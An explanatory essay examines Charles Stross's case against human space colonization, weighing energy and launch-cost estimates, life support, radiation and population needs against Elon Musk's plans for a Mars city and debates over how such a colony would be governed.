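# Charles Stross on Space Colonization and Elon Musk's Mars Plans

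## What is Stross arguing against, and what does he claim?

Charles Stross, a British science fiction writer, argues that people are unlikely to settle other planets or stars. He first made the case in *The High Frontier, Redux*, an essay he posted on his blog on 16 June 2007, and he has returned to it in later essays, interviews and talks. He has since also argued against both Elon Musk's plan for a city on Mars and longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority.

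Before he wrote fiction for a living, Stross took a pharmacy degree in 1986 and qualified as a pharmacist a year later, according to *Charles Stross* (2016), a profile in the science fiction trade magazine Locus. He then retrained in computer science and worked as a programmer and technical writer until 2000. Between 2001 and 2004 he published the linked stories that became *Accelerando* (2005), a novel full of the technologies that optimists about space hope for. In the 2007 essay he names some of them: starwisps (very light probes pushed by a beam of energy), the transfer of minds into machines, and artificial intelligence able to run a mission alone. He admits he used them "shamelessly" in the novel, and he leaves them out of his estimates because nobody knows how to build them.

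### Exploration and colonization

Stross complains that people expect him to be enthusiastic about everything to do with space because he writes about spaceships. He supports space exploration, which means sending probes or crews to study places beyond Earth and return data. But he has doubts about space colonization, or settlement, which means people living permanently beyond Earth and raising families there.

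Stross calls exploring the solar system a "no-brainer" and offers a reason to send astronauts to Mars. Radio signals take up to 30 minutes to get there, by his figure, which makes steering robots from Earth tedious. A crew on Mars or in orbit around it could direct them better. The Moon is only 1.3 light-seconds away, so he would leave most of the work there to machines operated from Earth.

Stross expects people to work further out in space the way crews work on oil platforms in the North Atlantic. They fly out for a long shift and then go home, and they don't move their children there. So a town on Mars where people grow up and grow old would contradict his claim, but a permanently staffed research base would not.

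### The hopes he answers

The essay's title refers to *The High Frontier*, a book by the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill. *After Skylab, 1973-1991*, a history of space habitat design, dates the book to 1976. O'Neill began his calculations in 1969, almost as a joke, as an exercise for the keenest students in an introductory physics course. In *The Colonization of Space* (1974), he distinguished exploration from colonization, as Stross does, but he wanted colonization. He wrote that space exploration so far resembled Antarctic exploration, with short expeditions that lived on supplies from home. He proposed communities that would live on sunlight and on material from the Moon and the asteroids.

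O'Neill thought planets were the wrong place to build. His full-size habitat is a pair of cylinders floating in space, each about four miles across and perhaps 16 miles long. Strips of land alternate with strips of window, and mirrors outside reflect daylight in. The cylinders rotate to simulate gravity. People standing on the inside of a cylinder of radius R that turns once every T seconds accelerate towards its axis at 4π²R/T². For O'Neill's largest model, with a radius of 3,200 metres and a period of 114 seconds, that is 9.7 metres per second squared, almost the same as gravity at the Earth's surface. His earliest possible dates were 1988 for a first community of 10,000 people and 2008 for the largest, with up to 20 million.

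He also had a plan to pay for the colonies. In *Space Colonies* (1976), an article for *The Futurist*, he put the cost of the first one at about $100 billion, give or take $50 billion. Lifting material from the Moon takes about a twentieth of the energy needed to lift it from Earth, so an electric launcher on the lunar surface would supply nearly all the raw material. Of the 10,000 residents, 4,000 would build more colonies and 6,000 would build satellites that collect solar power and beam it to Earth. Selling the electricity would repay the investment.

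Nobody built any of what O'Neill proposed, but his proposal is an answer to the charge that settlers would have nothing to sell. Stross does not discuss that answer in the 2007 essay. He mentions O'Neill's cylinders in one line and writes mostly about starships, the Moon and Mars.

O'Neill also supplied much of the imagery that Stross dislikes, describing space as a new frontier a thousand times richer than the New World of 500 years ago. The Space Studies Institute, O'Neill's own organisation, credits him in *The High Frontier* with a belief in "the power of individuals carving out pockets of life" in a dead solar system. Stross replies that crossing an ocean to farm was once worthwhile because there was good land on the far side, which disease had emptied of its inhabitants. Mars has no such land. He prefers a comparison from the novelist Bruce Sterling, who said he would believe in people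 settling Mars at about the time he saw them settling the Gobi Desert, which is far more hospitable and much easier to reach.

At a talk in Washington some years later, Stross traced the frontier language to two sources. *The rapture of the wonks*, in The Space Review, reports that he described the Soviet space programme as an heir of Cosmism, a Russian movement that placed humanity's future among the stars. The American programme drew on manifest destiny, the nineteenth-century belief that the United States was bound to spread across its continent. He joked that together they make "a very heady brew".

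The backup argument, which does not depend on any of this history, is that humanity should live on several worlds so that one catastrophe cannot end it. Practical Ethics' *The goodness of being multi-planetary* recounts that Arthur C. Clarke made this argument in the 1950s and that Musk gives it as a reason for going to Mars. If two worlds each have a one in ten chance of destruction over some period, and the risks are independent, the chance of losing both is one in a hundred. This calculation holds only if the colony is self-sustaining, meaning that it would survive if supplies from Earth stopped.

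In 2007, Stross called the argument against keeping all of humanity's eggs in one basket "an appeal to sentimentality". He wrote that a planet-wide catastrophe would kill everyone now on Earth, and that the extinction of the species cannot matter to the dead.

That is a poor argument, since by the same reasoning nobody should make a will. In *Interstellar Conundrum* (2007), on his interstellar flight blog Centauri Dreams, Paul Gilster said the argument baffled him and asked why the beneficiaries should not be our great-grandchildren. Stross made a better argument in the comments. He wrote that a colony does nothing for the people left at home, and that the effort of building one could arguably prevent or soften any catastrophe it would escape. If a comet is coming, he would rather people "deal with the bloody comet" than build a lifeboat for "a self-selected elite". Gilster replied that their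 views were closer than he had thought.

In this form, the objection is about the best use of money. It is strong for dangers people can foresee but weaker for unforeseen ones, which are a large part of the reason for wanting a backup.

### The claim in three parts

The day after the essay appeared, a reader submitted it to Slashdot, a technology news forum. That post, OriginalArlen's *The Impossibility of Colonizing the Galaxy* (2007), described Stross's case as "unarguable" and set him against Stephen Hawking, who had called colonization vital for the survival of the species. Who was right? Stross joined the thread almost at once, because the headline had him wrong. He was "not saying space colonization is impossible per se", he wrote, and he reduced the essay to three claims:

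1. Colonization is "really really difficult without breakthroughs in a number of key technologies", and nobody can be certain that those breakthroughs will happen.
2. It will bring no economic return on the investment.
3. The motives for it are essentially quasi-religious and ideological.

In the essay, Stross calls a breakthrough a "magic wand", and he finds some more plausible than others. He takes the idea of a space elevator seriously. This is a cable from the ground to orbit that vehicles could climb, and he thinks it might one day bring the price of a trip to the Moon below $100,000. He also discusses cancer treatments good enough to make cosmic radiation tolerable, and hibernation for long flights. He says travel to the stars would need "outrageous amounts of cheap energy", and he estimates how much.

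Stross's claim about money doesn't depend on his claim about difficulty. A much cheaper rocket would lower the cost of getting to Mars, but the settlers would still have nothing to export. Stross is blunter about colonies around other stars. He says that even successful ones would have no economic effect on Earth beyond the expense of sending them.

His third claim concerns why people want colonies and has no direct bearing on whether colonies would work. In a 2008 interview, Locus' *Charles Stross* (2008), he said that space colonization "isn't an economic issue; it's a religious one", and that the faith was "almost enough to drive it to completion". He added, "god help the people who go along". So he grants that belief can sustain a project that makes no financial sense. One of Gilster's commenters had made much the same point in 2007 by quoting A. D. Gordon, a father of the kibbutz movement,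 whose call to settle and work the land was close to religious in tone, and those settlements exist. If Stross is right about the motives, he has explained why people keep proposing colonies that will not pay and given a reason to examine their forecasts closely, but he has not shown that the colonies will fail.

Stross has also said what would change his mind. Nick Beckstead, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sought him out because others had recommended him as one of the best-informed pessimists. *Charles Stross*, Beckstead's notes on their conversation, reports that Stross thought settlement by biological humans looked extremely hard. He saw no insurmountable obstacle, even to colonizing other stars, given advanced artificial intelligence or uploading (copying a mind into a computer), but he considered it an open question whether either technology is possible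 in principle.

This puts him nearer to the optimists than his reputation suggests. Beckstead's review *Will we eventually be able to colonize other stars?* (2014) reports that the people who seemed most informed generally expected space colonization to be possible eventually. Beckstead found no book or scientific paper arguing that it was infeasible in principle. Stross does not argue that either, but he disputes the idea that people with bodies like ours will colonize space using the technology now in sight.

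### The same limits in his fiction

Stross's novels follow this rule, and he was writing that way years before the blog post. An essay in the science fiction magazine Strange Horizons cites the *Accelerando* stories as an example of the genre's turn away from astronauts who take their environment with them or remake a planet to suit themselves, and towards a future in which only radically altered humans spread into the galaxy.

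Stross was working out the background of *Saturn's Children* (2008) when the essay came out, and he told *Locus* that the problems posed by the novel and the essay had the same answer. He said human beings make space colonization impossible. Robots don't need oxygen and need not mind a journey of decades, so in the novel humanity is extinct and its machines have inherited the solar system. The heroine is a sex robot built a year after the last man died. In Washington, Stross suggested settling space by altering people rather than planets, but he remarked that this future attracts no one, since people who romanticize living on Mars don't picture having their skin replaced with aluminium.

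*Neptune's Brood* (2013), set thousands of years later among the androids' descendants, addresses how money would work between stars. Nothing in the book's economy travels faster than light, so ordinary cash is useless for interstellar trade because it may be worthless by the time it arrives. According to Matt Hilliard's review in Strange Horizons, star systems instead trade in "slow money", a currency backed by the wealth of a whole system. Other star systems have to countersign each payment, which takes years because the signals must travel between them.

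Founding a colony costs so much that the colony starts in debt to its parent system. Its only hope of repaying is to found colonies of its own and collect the same debt from them. Expansion therefore never stops, and the people who control the lending end up with nearly all the wealth. Stross had said that colonies would bring no return, but here he invents a form of finance, much like a pyramid scheme, that could pay for them anyway. He told Beckstead that a real colony would also be hard to finance, since no existing institution copes well with unprecedented ventures that take decades or centuries to pay off.

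### His main essays and talks

- **2007:** *The High Frontier, Redux*, on the distances, energy and cost of reaching other worlds.
- **2010:** *Insufficient Data*, on how many people a technological civilization needs (at least 100 million, in the extract that Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* reprints), and *Space Cadets*, on why a colony would disappoint libertarians.
- **2017:** *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany.
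- **2023:** a talk on technology billionaires who, in words that Willison quotes in *5 posts tagged "charlie-stross"*, "mistook a dystopia for a road map".
- **2021, 2024 and 2025:** further pieces in which he returns to these themes.

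## Could people reach other worlds and live there at a bearable cost?

Stross begins *The High Frontier, Redux* with a scale model in which one astronomical unit (AU), the distance from the Earth to the Sun, is one centimetre. Jupiter is about two inches from the Sun, and Neptune is a foot away. The Oort cloud, a shell of comets, ends half a kilometre out. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, is 267,000 AU away. Stross mistakenly converts this to "just under two and a third kilometres", but 267,000 centimetres is 2.67 kilometres. Paul Gilster noted the discrepancy on Centauri Dreams and said he wouldn't be surprised if the mistake were his own.

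Stross estimated that a probe needs two to five years to reach Jupiter, and Proxima is about 50,000 times as far. He also thought Proxima was a poor place to look for a habitable planet. Gilster replied by quoting the astronomer Greg Laughlin, who expected the star to have several planets of about Earth's mass, and astronomers found one in 2016.

### The energy for a starship

Stross imagines the smallest crewed starship he can. It is a 2,000-kilogram capsule, about the size of the Mercury capsules of the 1960s, holding one astronaut and a robotic factory able to rebuild a civilization. To reach Proxima in 42 years it must travel at a tenth of the speed of light, or 3 × 10⁷ metres per second. Its kinetic energy is

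E = ½mv² = ½ × 2,000 × (3 × 10⁷)² = 9 × 10¹⁷ joules.

Braking at the far end doubles this to 1.8 × 10¹⁸ joules, which Stross rounds up to 2 × 10¹⁸. He uses Newton's formula for kinetic energy instead of Einstein's, but the difference is under 1%. His error is larger for time dilation, the slowing of a moving clock. He expects it to amount to hours or days over the voyage, but it comes to about 11 weeks.

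He then says that the world runs on about 4 terawatts of electricity, so the trip would use roughly five days of global output. The 4-terawatt figure was too high for 2007, when power stations produced about 20,000 terawatt-hours, an average of 2.3 terawatts. The average is now about 3.5 terawatts. At those rates, the capsule would have needed nine days of the world's electricity when he wrote and would need six today.

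At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the bill would be $50 billion. A rich government could pay that, so the energy cost alone does not rule out the voyage. The real difficulty is in the problems Stross assumes away. His capsule receives power from home across light years without losses and turns all of it into motion without using propellant. Gas between the stars does not slow it down, and its life support runs for decades without failure. Stross admits that the capsule is close to needing a "magic wand" and calls the result a lower bound.

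Stross also makes a rougher estimate for a generation ship, whose passengers live and die on the way. He assumes 200 people, ten tonnes of ship for each of them, and a speed of 1% of light speed, which means a journey of about 420 years. The same formula gives 1.8 × 10¹⁹ joules with braking, or about two months of the world's electricity today. That is ten times as much energy as the capsule needs in total, but a twentieth as much per passenger. Stross's stronger objections to this ship are social. Nobody has built institutions that stay stable for so long, and he thinks that shutting a whole city in a ship for centuries "probably qualifies as a crime against humanity".

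The case for slow ships is even stronger if they have to carry their own propellant. A rocket's starting mass divided by its final mass is e^(Δv/u), where Δv is the total change in speed and u the exhaust speed. One of Stross's readers mentioned a still-theoretical fusion engine whose exhaust would move at about 1,275 kilometres per second. To reach a tenth of light speed, a ship with this engine would have to start 16 billion times as heavy as its payload, and it would have no propellant left for braking. At 1% of light speed, the ratio would be about 110, including propellant for braking.

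Gilster's reply concentrated on ships that don't carry their energy source. Greg Matloff, a solar sail researcher he had interviewed, calculated that sunlight on an ultra-thin sail could push even a large ship to the nearest star in about a thousand years. The physicist Robert Forward had designed a faster system, in which a giant lens in the outer solar system would focus a laser beam from near Mercury's orbit onto a sail. In theory, a crew could reach Epsilon Eridani, 10.5 light years away, and return within a lifetime. Gilster called the construction an engineering nightmare because the lenses would be hundreds of kilometres across, but he didn't mind if the preparation took ten thousand years.

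Stross answered that he only wanted to keep "a realistic view of what we know we *can* achieve". Forward's scheme uses known physics, so it is a fair reply to the claim that interstellar travel is impossible, but Stross had not made that claim. Matloff's sail takes more than twice as long as the generation ship that Stross had already rejected on humane grounds.

### What a kilogram costs

Inside the solar system, price matters more than energy. In 2007 Stross cited an optimistic estimate of $15,000 per kilogram to the Moon on the cheap rockets then in development. An extreme estimate was $165 per kilogram, for a rocket whose flights cost only three times as much as their propellant. At that price a 100-kilogram astronaut could go for $16,500, but a Russian Orlan spacesuit weighs another 112 kilograms and a habitat weighs tonnes. He put a tourist's one-way fare at $50,000 at the very least,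 and more realistically at $1 million. For Mars, he thought $20,000 per kilogram was the lowest price anyone could hope for. He concluded that "we are not going there with rockets", or at least not with conventional ones.

The cost of sending a kilogram to orbit has fallen from roughly $55,000 in the Space Shuttle era to a few thousand dollars now, according to Brown's *Sending a kilogram to orbit cost roughly $55,000* (2026). SpaceX, Musk's company, lists its partly reusable Falcon 9 at $69.85 million for up to 22,000 kilograms. A customer who fills the rocket therefore pays $3,175 a kilogram, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Launch-Price Paradox* (2026), an article on an investment site. A customer with a 50-kilogram satellite pays $7,000 a kilogram to share a flight, up from $5,000 in 2019. SpaceX's reusable boosters are hardly experimental any more. The company says it has launched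 more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit every year since 2023 (Fortune, 2026).

Large-scale travel to Mars depends on Starship, the large, fully reusable rocket that SpaceX is developing to carry 100 tonnes to orbit. The company had spent $15 billion on it by spring 2026, according to The Space Review's *Starships are meant to eventually fly* (2026). On the 12th test flight, in May, several booster engines failed and the booster hit the sea at nearly 1,500 kilometres per hour.

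Progress after that was quick. Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test* (2026) reports that Starship first reached orbit on 28 September. On 14 November the launch tower's arms caught a returning upper stage for the first time. SpaceX called off catching the booster on that flight, but Dinner (2026) notes in *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test* that it had earlier recovered three boosters of an older version and reused two. By mid-November SpaceX had not reused an upper stage or transferred propellant between two Starships in orbit, which a Mars flight would need. The company has not published a price.

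If landing a kilogram on Mars requires lifting ten to Earth orbit, most of it propellant, then at Falcon 9's price each kilogram landed costs about $32,000, which is more than Stross guessed. Nexithon Technologies cites a model in which Starship reaches $200 a kilogram to orbit by the mid-2030s, which would lower the cost of landing a kilogram on Mars to $2,000. The most hopeful projections put the price to orbit below $100 a kilogram, which would lower the Mars cost to less than $1,000, but Brown says they depend on full reuse, frequent flights and full payloads.

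An expedition member who uses 10 kilograms of supplies a day needs 9 tonnes for 900 days. Delivering them costs $180 million at $20,000 a kilogram and $9 million at $1,000. At the lower price, a government could keep a dozen scientists on Mars for less than the cost of many satellites. A settler who never goes home needs 3.65 tonnes every year, which costs $3.65 million to deliver even at $1,000 a kilogram.

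Stross had allowed for cheap transport. He cited a cost of $350 a kilogram to geosynchronous orbit for a space elevator, and thought settlement would "begin to look economically feasible" at such prices. If Starship gets to $200 a kilogram, rockets will provide much of the cheap transport he expected from the elevator, and his remark about rockets will look wrong. The rest of his case would stand, because his next point was that humans evolved to thrive on perhaps a tenth of the Earth's surface.

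### Air, water, food and bodies

Maciej Cegłowski calls life support "the biggest technical obstacle to the human exploration of Mars" in *A Primer on Long-Duration Life Support* (2026). Each astronaut needs 840 grams of oxygen, 2.8 kilograms of drinking water and 1.8 kilograms of dried food a day, as well as washing water, clothes and toilet supplies. He estimates that four people on a 1,000-day mission would use 48 tonnes, or 12 kilograms per person per day, which is close to Stross's figure of ten.

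The remedy is closed-loop life support, equipment that recycles air, water and waste so that a crew needs few new supplies. NASA wants to recover 98% of the water on a Mars mission, and Cegłowski describes four machines that would together reach that figure. One condenses moisture from the cabin air and recovers 64%, a urine distiller adds 26%, a brine dryer adds 7%, and an oven for faeces adds the last 1%. The crew needs all four, so Stross's assumption of zero failures on a 42-year voyage to Proxima is generous. If each machine had a 1% chance per year of breaking down beyond repair, the chance of losing at least one would be 33% over ten years and 82% over the whole voyage.

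The food problem is further from being solved. Nobody makes meals that stay nutritious and appetizing for five years without refrigeration, and crews have tended to eat only about 80% of their rations. Growing food takes a lot of room, and mould has killed some of the crops astronauts planted in space.

In his comment thread, Stross wished somebody would keep a sealed biosphere going for a year, even with only one person inside. Chinese researchers came close in 2017 and 2018, when volunteers took turns living in Lunar Palace 1, a sealed laboratory in Beijing, for a total of 370 days. The laboratory recycled about 98% of its materials, but the volunteers lived in Earth's gravity and had help available just outside.

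Several readers objected that Stross priced everything as if it had to come from Earth. Mars has ice, which settlers could mine for water and split to make oxygen. SpaceX has similar plans for the Moon, and its *S-1/A* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, lists an electromagnetic launcher there much like O'Neill's. Local water would help, but even without water and oxygen, the food, clothes and toilet supplies on Cegłowski's list come to 3.6 kilograms per settler per day. At $1,000 a kilogram, importing them would cost $1.3 million a year for each settler, not counting spare parts.

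Settlers would also need protection from radiation. NASA's Curiosity rover measured about 0.64 millisieverts a day on the Martian surface, roughly a hundred times the natural background on Earth. At that rate, a settler without shielding would pass NASA's career limit for astronauts, 600 millisieverts, in under three years. A few metres of soil over the roof would greatly reduce the dose, but it would also make a Martian home more like Stross's description of space colonies as "a succession of cramped metal rooms".

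Much less is known about the effects of low gravity. Astronauts on the International Space Station exercise for hours a day to limit the loss of bone and muscle. Their bones still lose so much calcium that it limits how much water the station can recover from their urine, according to Cegłowski. Stross conceded to a reader that weightlessness need not stop a voyage, because the cosmonaut Valery Polyakov had spent 438 days on the Mir space station and come home. But settlers on Mars would live in 38% of the Earth's gravity, and nobody knows whether that is enough to keep an adult healthy for decades. The only people with any experience of partial gravity are the Apollo astronauts, who spent at most three days on the Moon.

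A settlement, unlike a research base, needs children, and there is no evidence on how they would fare off Earth. Aviation Week's *Is SpaceX’s Mars Mission Based On An Unproven—And Dangerous—Premise?* (2026) calls it an untested assumption that people can reproduce and thrive on another planet. No woman has been pregnant in space for more than a few days, if at all, and the first test would be an experiment on a child who could not consent.

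### The desert and the oil platform

Bruce Sterling questioned the motive for settling Mars by comparing it with the Gobi Desert. He reckoned that Mars was five hundred times as expensive and difficult to reach, yet nobody is rushing to live in the Gobi. Nomads have lived there for centuries, as one of Stross's readers objected, but they breathe the air and their animals eat the grass. The example suggests that people settle harsh places where the land can feed them.

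Another reader, Josh, brought up Phoenix, Las Vegas and the Mormons' journey to Salt Lake. He thought people would pay a great deal to get away from governments they disliked, and that the Gobi would fill up too if the world promised to leave its settlers alone. Stross replied that he would "raise you Jonestown", the commune in Guyana where more than 900 followers of an American preacher died in 1978. Jonestown is a warning about what such colonies may be like, but it doesn't show that nobody would found one.

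A lack of exports might not stop people who had other reasons to go. Jonathan Vos Post, also in the comments, estimated that a covered wagon with its animals and provisions had cost a family $100,000 to $250,000 in 2007 dollars. He predicted that millions would move to Mars once they could go for the same price. At $1,000 a kilogram, $250,000 pays for 250 kilograms, about the weight of a family of four without luggage.

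The pioneers could also stop paying once they arrived, because they could farm. A settlement needs exports only as long as it needs imports. Freight would cost about $1.3 billion a year for a thousand Martians who imported only food, clothes and toilet supplies, and a church, a government or a billionaire could pay that for a while. Stross's economic argument therefore doesn't rule out a settlement founded for reasons other than profit, but it means the settlement would depend on its donors until it could make nearly everything it used.

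Stross's comparison with crews on North Atlantic oil platforms is a better guide to who will work in space than to how long they will stay. An oil worker can fly home by helicopter after a few weeks. A worker on Mars would spend six months travelling each way and have to wait for the planets to line up before returning, so the shortest practical shift would be about two and a half years. With fares that high, an employer would prefer people who stayed for ten years. Long contracts could produce a town of ageing specialists with no children, more settled than an oil platform but short of a colony.

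### Robots instead of crews

Stross expects robots to do most of the heavy work more than a million kilometres from Earth. His practical reason for sending people to Mars is the signal delay. The delay is at most about 22 minutes each way, not 30, so an operator on Earth would wait up to 45 minutes for a reply. The alternative he names is robots that can work without direct human supervision.

More capable AI would remove that reason for sending a crew. A robot that can plan its own work and clear a jammed drill doesn't need a supervisor in orbit. AI would also make settlement easier, because machines could build and test a habitat before anyone arrived. But it would take away much of the work that residents might have gone there to do, and it would not change how their bodies respond to radiation or low gravity.

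AI makes more difference to travel between the stars. Autonomous AI has advanced more since Stross wrote than any other technology he left out of his energy calculation. George Dvorsky, a Canadian futurist, objected in *Stross: Space colonization is not in our future* (2007) that Stross had dismissed machine minds too easily. Dvorsky thought biological humans would "have no role to play in space" and that self-replicating probes would do the work. He added that travel time means little to a machine, which need not experience it as we do.

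Without a passenger to keep alive, Stross's two-tonne capsule could travel at 1% of light speed and take 420 years. By his formula, it would then need a hundredth of the energy, or about an hour and a half of the world's electricity. Stross doubted that a probe much lighter than a tonne or two could send its findings home, so the saving comes from the lower speed, not a smaller craft. All the other problems with propulsion remain.

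Dvorsky also expected civilizations to have superintelligent machines and command of most of their solar system's energy, and he was fairly convinced that propulsion would not stop them. Stross had already answered that kind of argument in his comment thread, where he declined to count on such technologies until someone showed they were possible. The two men hardly disagree about people, since Dvorsky also thought humans would stay at home.

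Stross has one reason for a crewed flight that would still hold if robots improved. He told a reader that he would rather see money spent on Mars expeditions than on aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons, because the first expedition, however far over budget, "will be one of the landmarks of history". He admitted that this view came from his romantic streak.

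## Could Musk's Mars city support and govern itself?

Elon Musk wants far more than the expedition Stross would pay for. At a congress in Mexico in 2016, he described a self-sustaining city of a million people. Each ship would carry about 100 of them, so moving everyone would take 10,000 trips. Earth and Mars line up for an efficient crossing only every 26 months, and he imagined fleets of 1,000 ships leaving together. He thought the city would take 40 to 100 years, or 20 to 50 of these launch windows, to become self-sustaining.

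SpaceX now talks of more than ten launches a day during each launch window, which lasts only a few weeks. Ten a day for 30 days would be 300 ships. With 100 passengers on each, moving a million people would take about 33 windows, or 72 years. That leaves no launches for tankers or for the millions of tonnes of cargo the company also expects to send.

Musk's dates have slipped repeatedly. In 2017 he aimed to land two cargo ships on Mars in 2022 and a crew in 2024. He later spoke of having a million people there by 2050. *There Is No Planet B* (2023), a pair of blog posts on the logistics, dismisses that date as implausible. In 2024 he announced uncrewed landings for the next launch window, at the end of 2026, and in May 2025 he gave that an even chance. The window has come, but by mid-November SpaceX had not refuelled a Starship in orbit, so none could leave for Mars.

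In February 2026, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX had already turned to building a "self-growing city" on the Moon first. He thought it could take less than ten years, compared with more than 20 for Mars, because ships can leave for the Moon every ten days and get there in two days. He expected to start on the Mars city in five to seven years.

A month earlier, SpaceX's board had tied part of Musk's pay to Mars. It granted him a billion restricted shares in 15 equal parts, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026), which draws on the company's stock-market filing. To collect them all, he must raise SpaceX's market value to $7.5 trillion and establish a permanent Mars colony with at least a million inhabitants. He receives none of the shares without the colony, however high the share price rises. At the $135 offering price in SpaceX's *Preliminary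 Prospectus* (2026), the grant would be worth $135 billion.

Musk's award is weak evidence that anyone will build the city. He holds 85.1% of the votes at SpaceX, and he loses nothing if the colony is never built. To receive the award, he must also still be working at SpaceX when the millionth settler arrives. He is 55, and by his own 2016 estimate he would be over 90 by then.

The condition sets a number of inhabitants but does not require that they could survive without supplies from Earth. Yet the company justifies the project with the backup argument, which holds only if they could. "We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs," it wrote in the filing, as Fortune (2026) reported.

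### How many people does it take?

In *Insufficient Data* (2010), Stross asked how many people a society needs to maintain today's technology. His lower bound was 100 million, and his upper bound was about a billion in the passage quoted by Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards* (2010). He reached the higher figure by adding up the populations of the places that supply this technology, which were North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and the industrial zones of China. Musk's city would have one million people, a hundredth of Stross's lower bound.

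The reason is specialization. A niche occupation may need only 500 experts, but maintaining that number means training 20 new ones a year, plus some to replace those who drop out. Stross thought that civil aviation alone might employ half a million people, which would be the entire workforce of a million Martians if half of them had jobs. Designing and building a space suit takes hundreds of people, if not thousands. In the extract that Equitable Growth reprints, he concluded that colonizing Mars might be practical if it could start with 100 million people.

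These are guesses, and Stross gave no survey of industries to support them. The economist Tyler Cowen, replying on Marginal Revolution, guessed that if the world had only a billion people, mostly from rich countries, they would be about 15% poorer than they are today. Crooked Timber's *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation* also finds a billion sufficient, and mentions space colonization as a case where Stross's minimum might matter. Neither reply tests his lower bound, which is the relevant one for Mars.

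Stross's figure is for keeping everything we have now, but settlers could do without much of it, including airlines. In the comments on Crooked Timber's *The Tasmania Effect* (2010), a reader pointed out that a sealed ship would not need medicine for germs that weren't aboard, or the complete US legal code. Britain began to industrialize with fewer than ten million people, though nobody could have lived on Mars with the tools of 1780. Settlers would also need some industries that people on Earth do without, such as making air.

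### Computer chips on Mars

Suppose each settler needs 100 new chips a year, including those in pumps, vehicles and medical equipment, and each chip measures one square centimetre. A standard silicon wafer yields about 600 such chips and weighs 128 grams, so a million people would use about 167,000 wafers a year, weighing 21 tonnes. Even if packaging made the chips five times as heavy, one Starship could carry a year's supply. At $1,000 a kilogram, freight would cost about $100 per settler a year.

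Making the chips on Mars would be much harder. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. It employs more than 40,000 people and buys parts from about 5,000 suppliers. ASML's staff alone would be 4% of the city's population, and the city would need other workers to make the chips themselves. Settlers could get by with less advanced chips, but they would still need very pure silicon, gases and chemicals.

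Imports therefore resolve Stross's objection only while the ships keep coming, and the residents of a backup colony would have to manage after the ships stop. A stockpile would help for a while, since chips keep for decades, but some medicines don't. Refrigerated insulin lasts two or three years, hardly longer than the wait for the next launch window plus the six-month flight. The settlers would have to make their own. That is at least possible on a small scale, because bacteria can produce insulin and a few kilograms a year would supply thousands of patients.

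Automation weakens the argument more than imports do. Stross counts people because they hold the skills a city needs and eventually retire. According to a reader at Crooked Timber, most of Stross's commenters in 2010 doubted that written records could preserve technical skills without live experts to explain the subtleties. An AI system that can answer questions and operate the equipment is closer to a live expert than to a manual, and it is easy to copy. It could replace many of those 500 specialists and the 20 trainees a year. But a city that relied on AI for expertise would depend more than any city on Earth on advanced chips, which are among the hardest things to make locally.

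Electricity is a more manageable problem than some critics suggest. Dust storms surround the whole planet every five or six years, and a colony could get through them with five or six times the usual number of solar panels. In July 2007, one such storm blocked 99% of the direct sunlight above NASA's Opportunity rover. Because dust also scatters light, the rover's panels still produced 128 watt-hours on one of the worst days, compared with about 700 before the storm. *There Is No Planet B* treats the 99% as a loss of all sunlight, not just direct sunlight, and concludes that a colony would need a hundred times as many panels. The alternative is a nuclear reactor, but its fuel would also have to be imported.

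### Who would be in charge?

The statistician Cosma Shalizi points out in *Import Substitution Is a Harsh Mistress* (2021) that engineers on Earth design machines for normal gravity, plentiful air and water, and surroundings big enough to absorb waste heat. To be self-sufficient, the settlers would need nearly everything redesigned, and a small population would have to pay for the work.

The local market might support only one producer in each industry, so goods would be worse than those from Earth and nobody could switch to a competitor. In what Shalizi calls "building socialism in one habitat", leaders would have to make people endure this by promising that their sacrifices would one day secure humanity's future.

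Stross had come to a similar conclusion in *Space Cadets* (2010), starting from safety instead of trade. Everyone in a sealed habitat depends on machinery they must maintain together, and nobody who dislikes the rules can simply leave. He called settling space "implicitly incompatible" with both libertarianism and the American frontier myth. The frontier appealed to people who wanted to run away from stifling conditions. He thought life in a colony would be at least somewhat more constrained than in the most bureaucratic European social democracies, and at worst like "North Korea in Space".

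Stross was writing about a real group of people. Nader Elhefnawy had observed in The Space Review in 2009 that a libertarian-conservative outlook predominated among people who followed space development online. He found this puzzling, and quoted another writer's remark that "space travel is mostly the creation of Hitler, Stalin, and Khrushchev". *The rapture of the wonks*, the later Space Review article on Stross's Washington talk, calls *Space Cadets* "devastating" and says that any talk by Robert Zubrin, the best-known American advocate of settling Mars, includes the promise of a rebirth of freedom.

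In *Conceptual Models of Space Colonization* (2024), Stross argued that the words "ship" and "colony" also mislead people. His earlier essay helps explain the problem with "ship". The crew of an early nineteenth-century sailing ship could maintain it with the tools and skills on board, but an airliner's crew cannot, and a spacecraft is more like an airliner. "Colony" suggests land that can feed the people who arrive. The model Stross offered in 2007, an oil platform, does not imply that the crew can maintain it unaided or live off the land.

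S. Andrew Swann, who writes libertarian-themed space opera, replied in 2010 that Stross was half wrong. He agreed that colonies would be horrendously expensive, that residents could not leave if they disliked how a colony was run, and that comparisons with the American frontier fail. But he said libertarians object to force, not to rules or collective effort. He argued that a colony would be compatible with libertarianism, however strict its rules, if it were privately run and everyone had chosen to live there.

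That is a good answer for the first settlers, who can read the contract before they leave, but not for their children, who never signed it and would depend on the owner for air. Swann defends the ideology but agrees with Stross about the business case. His private colony needs investors, and he says nobody has a compelling reason to build one until there is substantial profit in it.

But collective upkeep need not lead to tyranny. Much of the Netherlands would flood if people stopped maintaining the dikes and pumps, and since the Middle Ages the Dutch have managed them through local water boards, which are among the country's oldest democratic institutions. The boards can tax landowners and make them do repairs, so they resemble the bossy social democracy Stross predicts more than his worst case. Leaving Mars would be harder, though, because a resident would wait up to 26 months for a flight,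 while a Dutch farmer could move inland.

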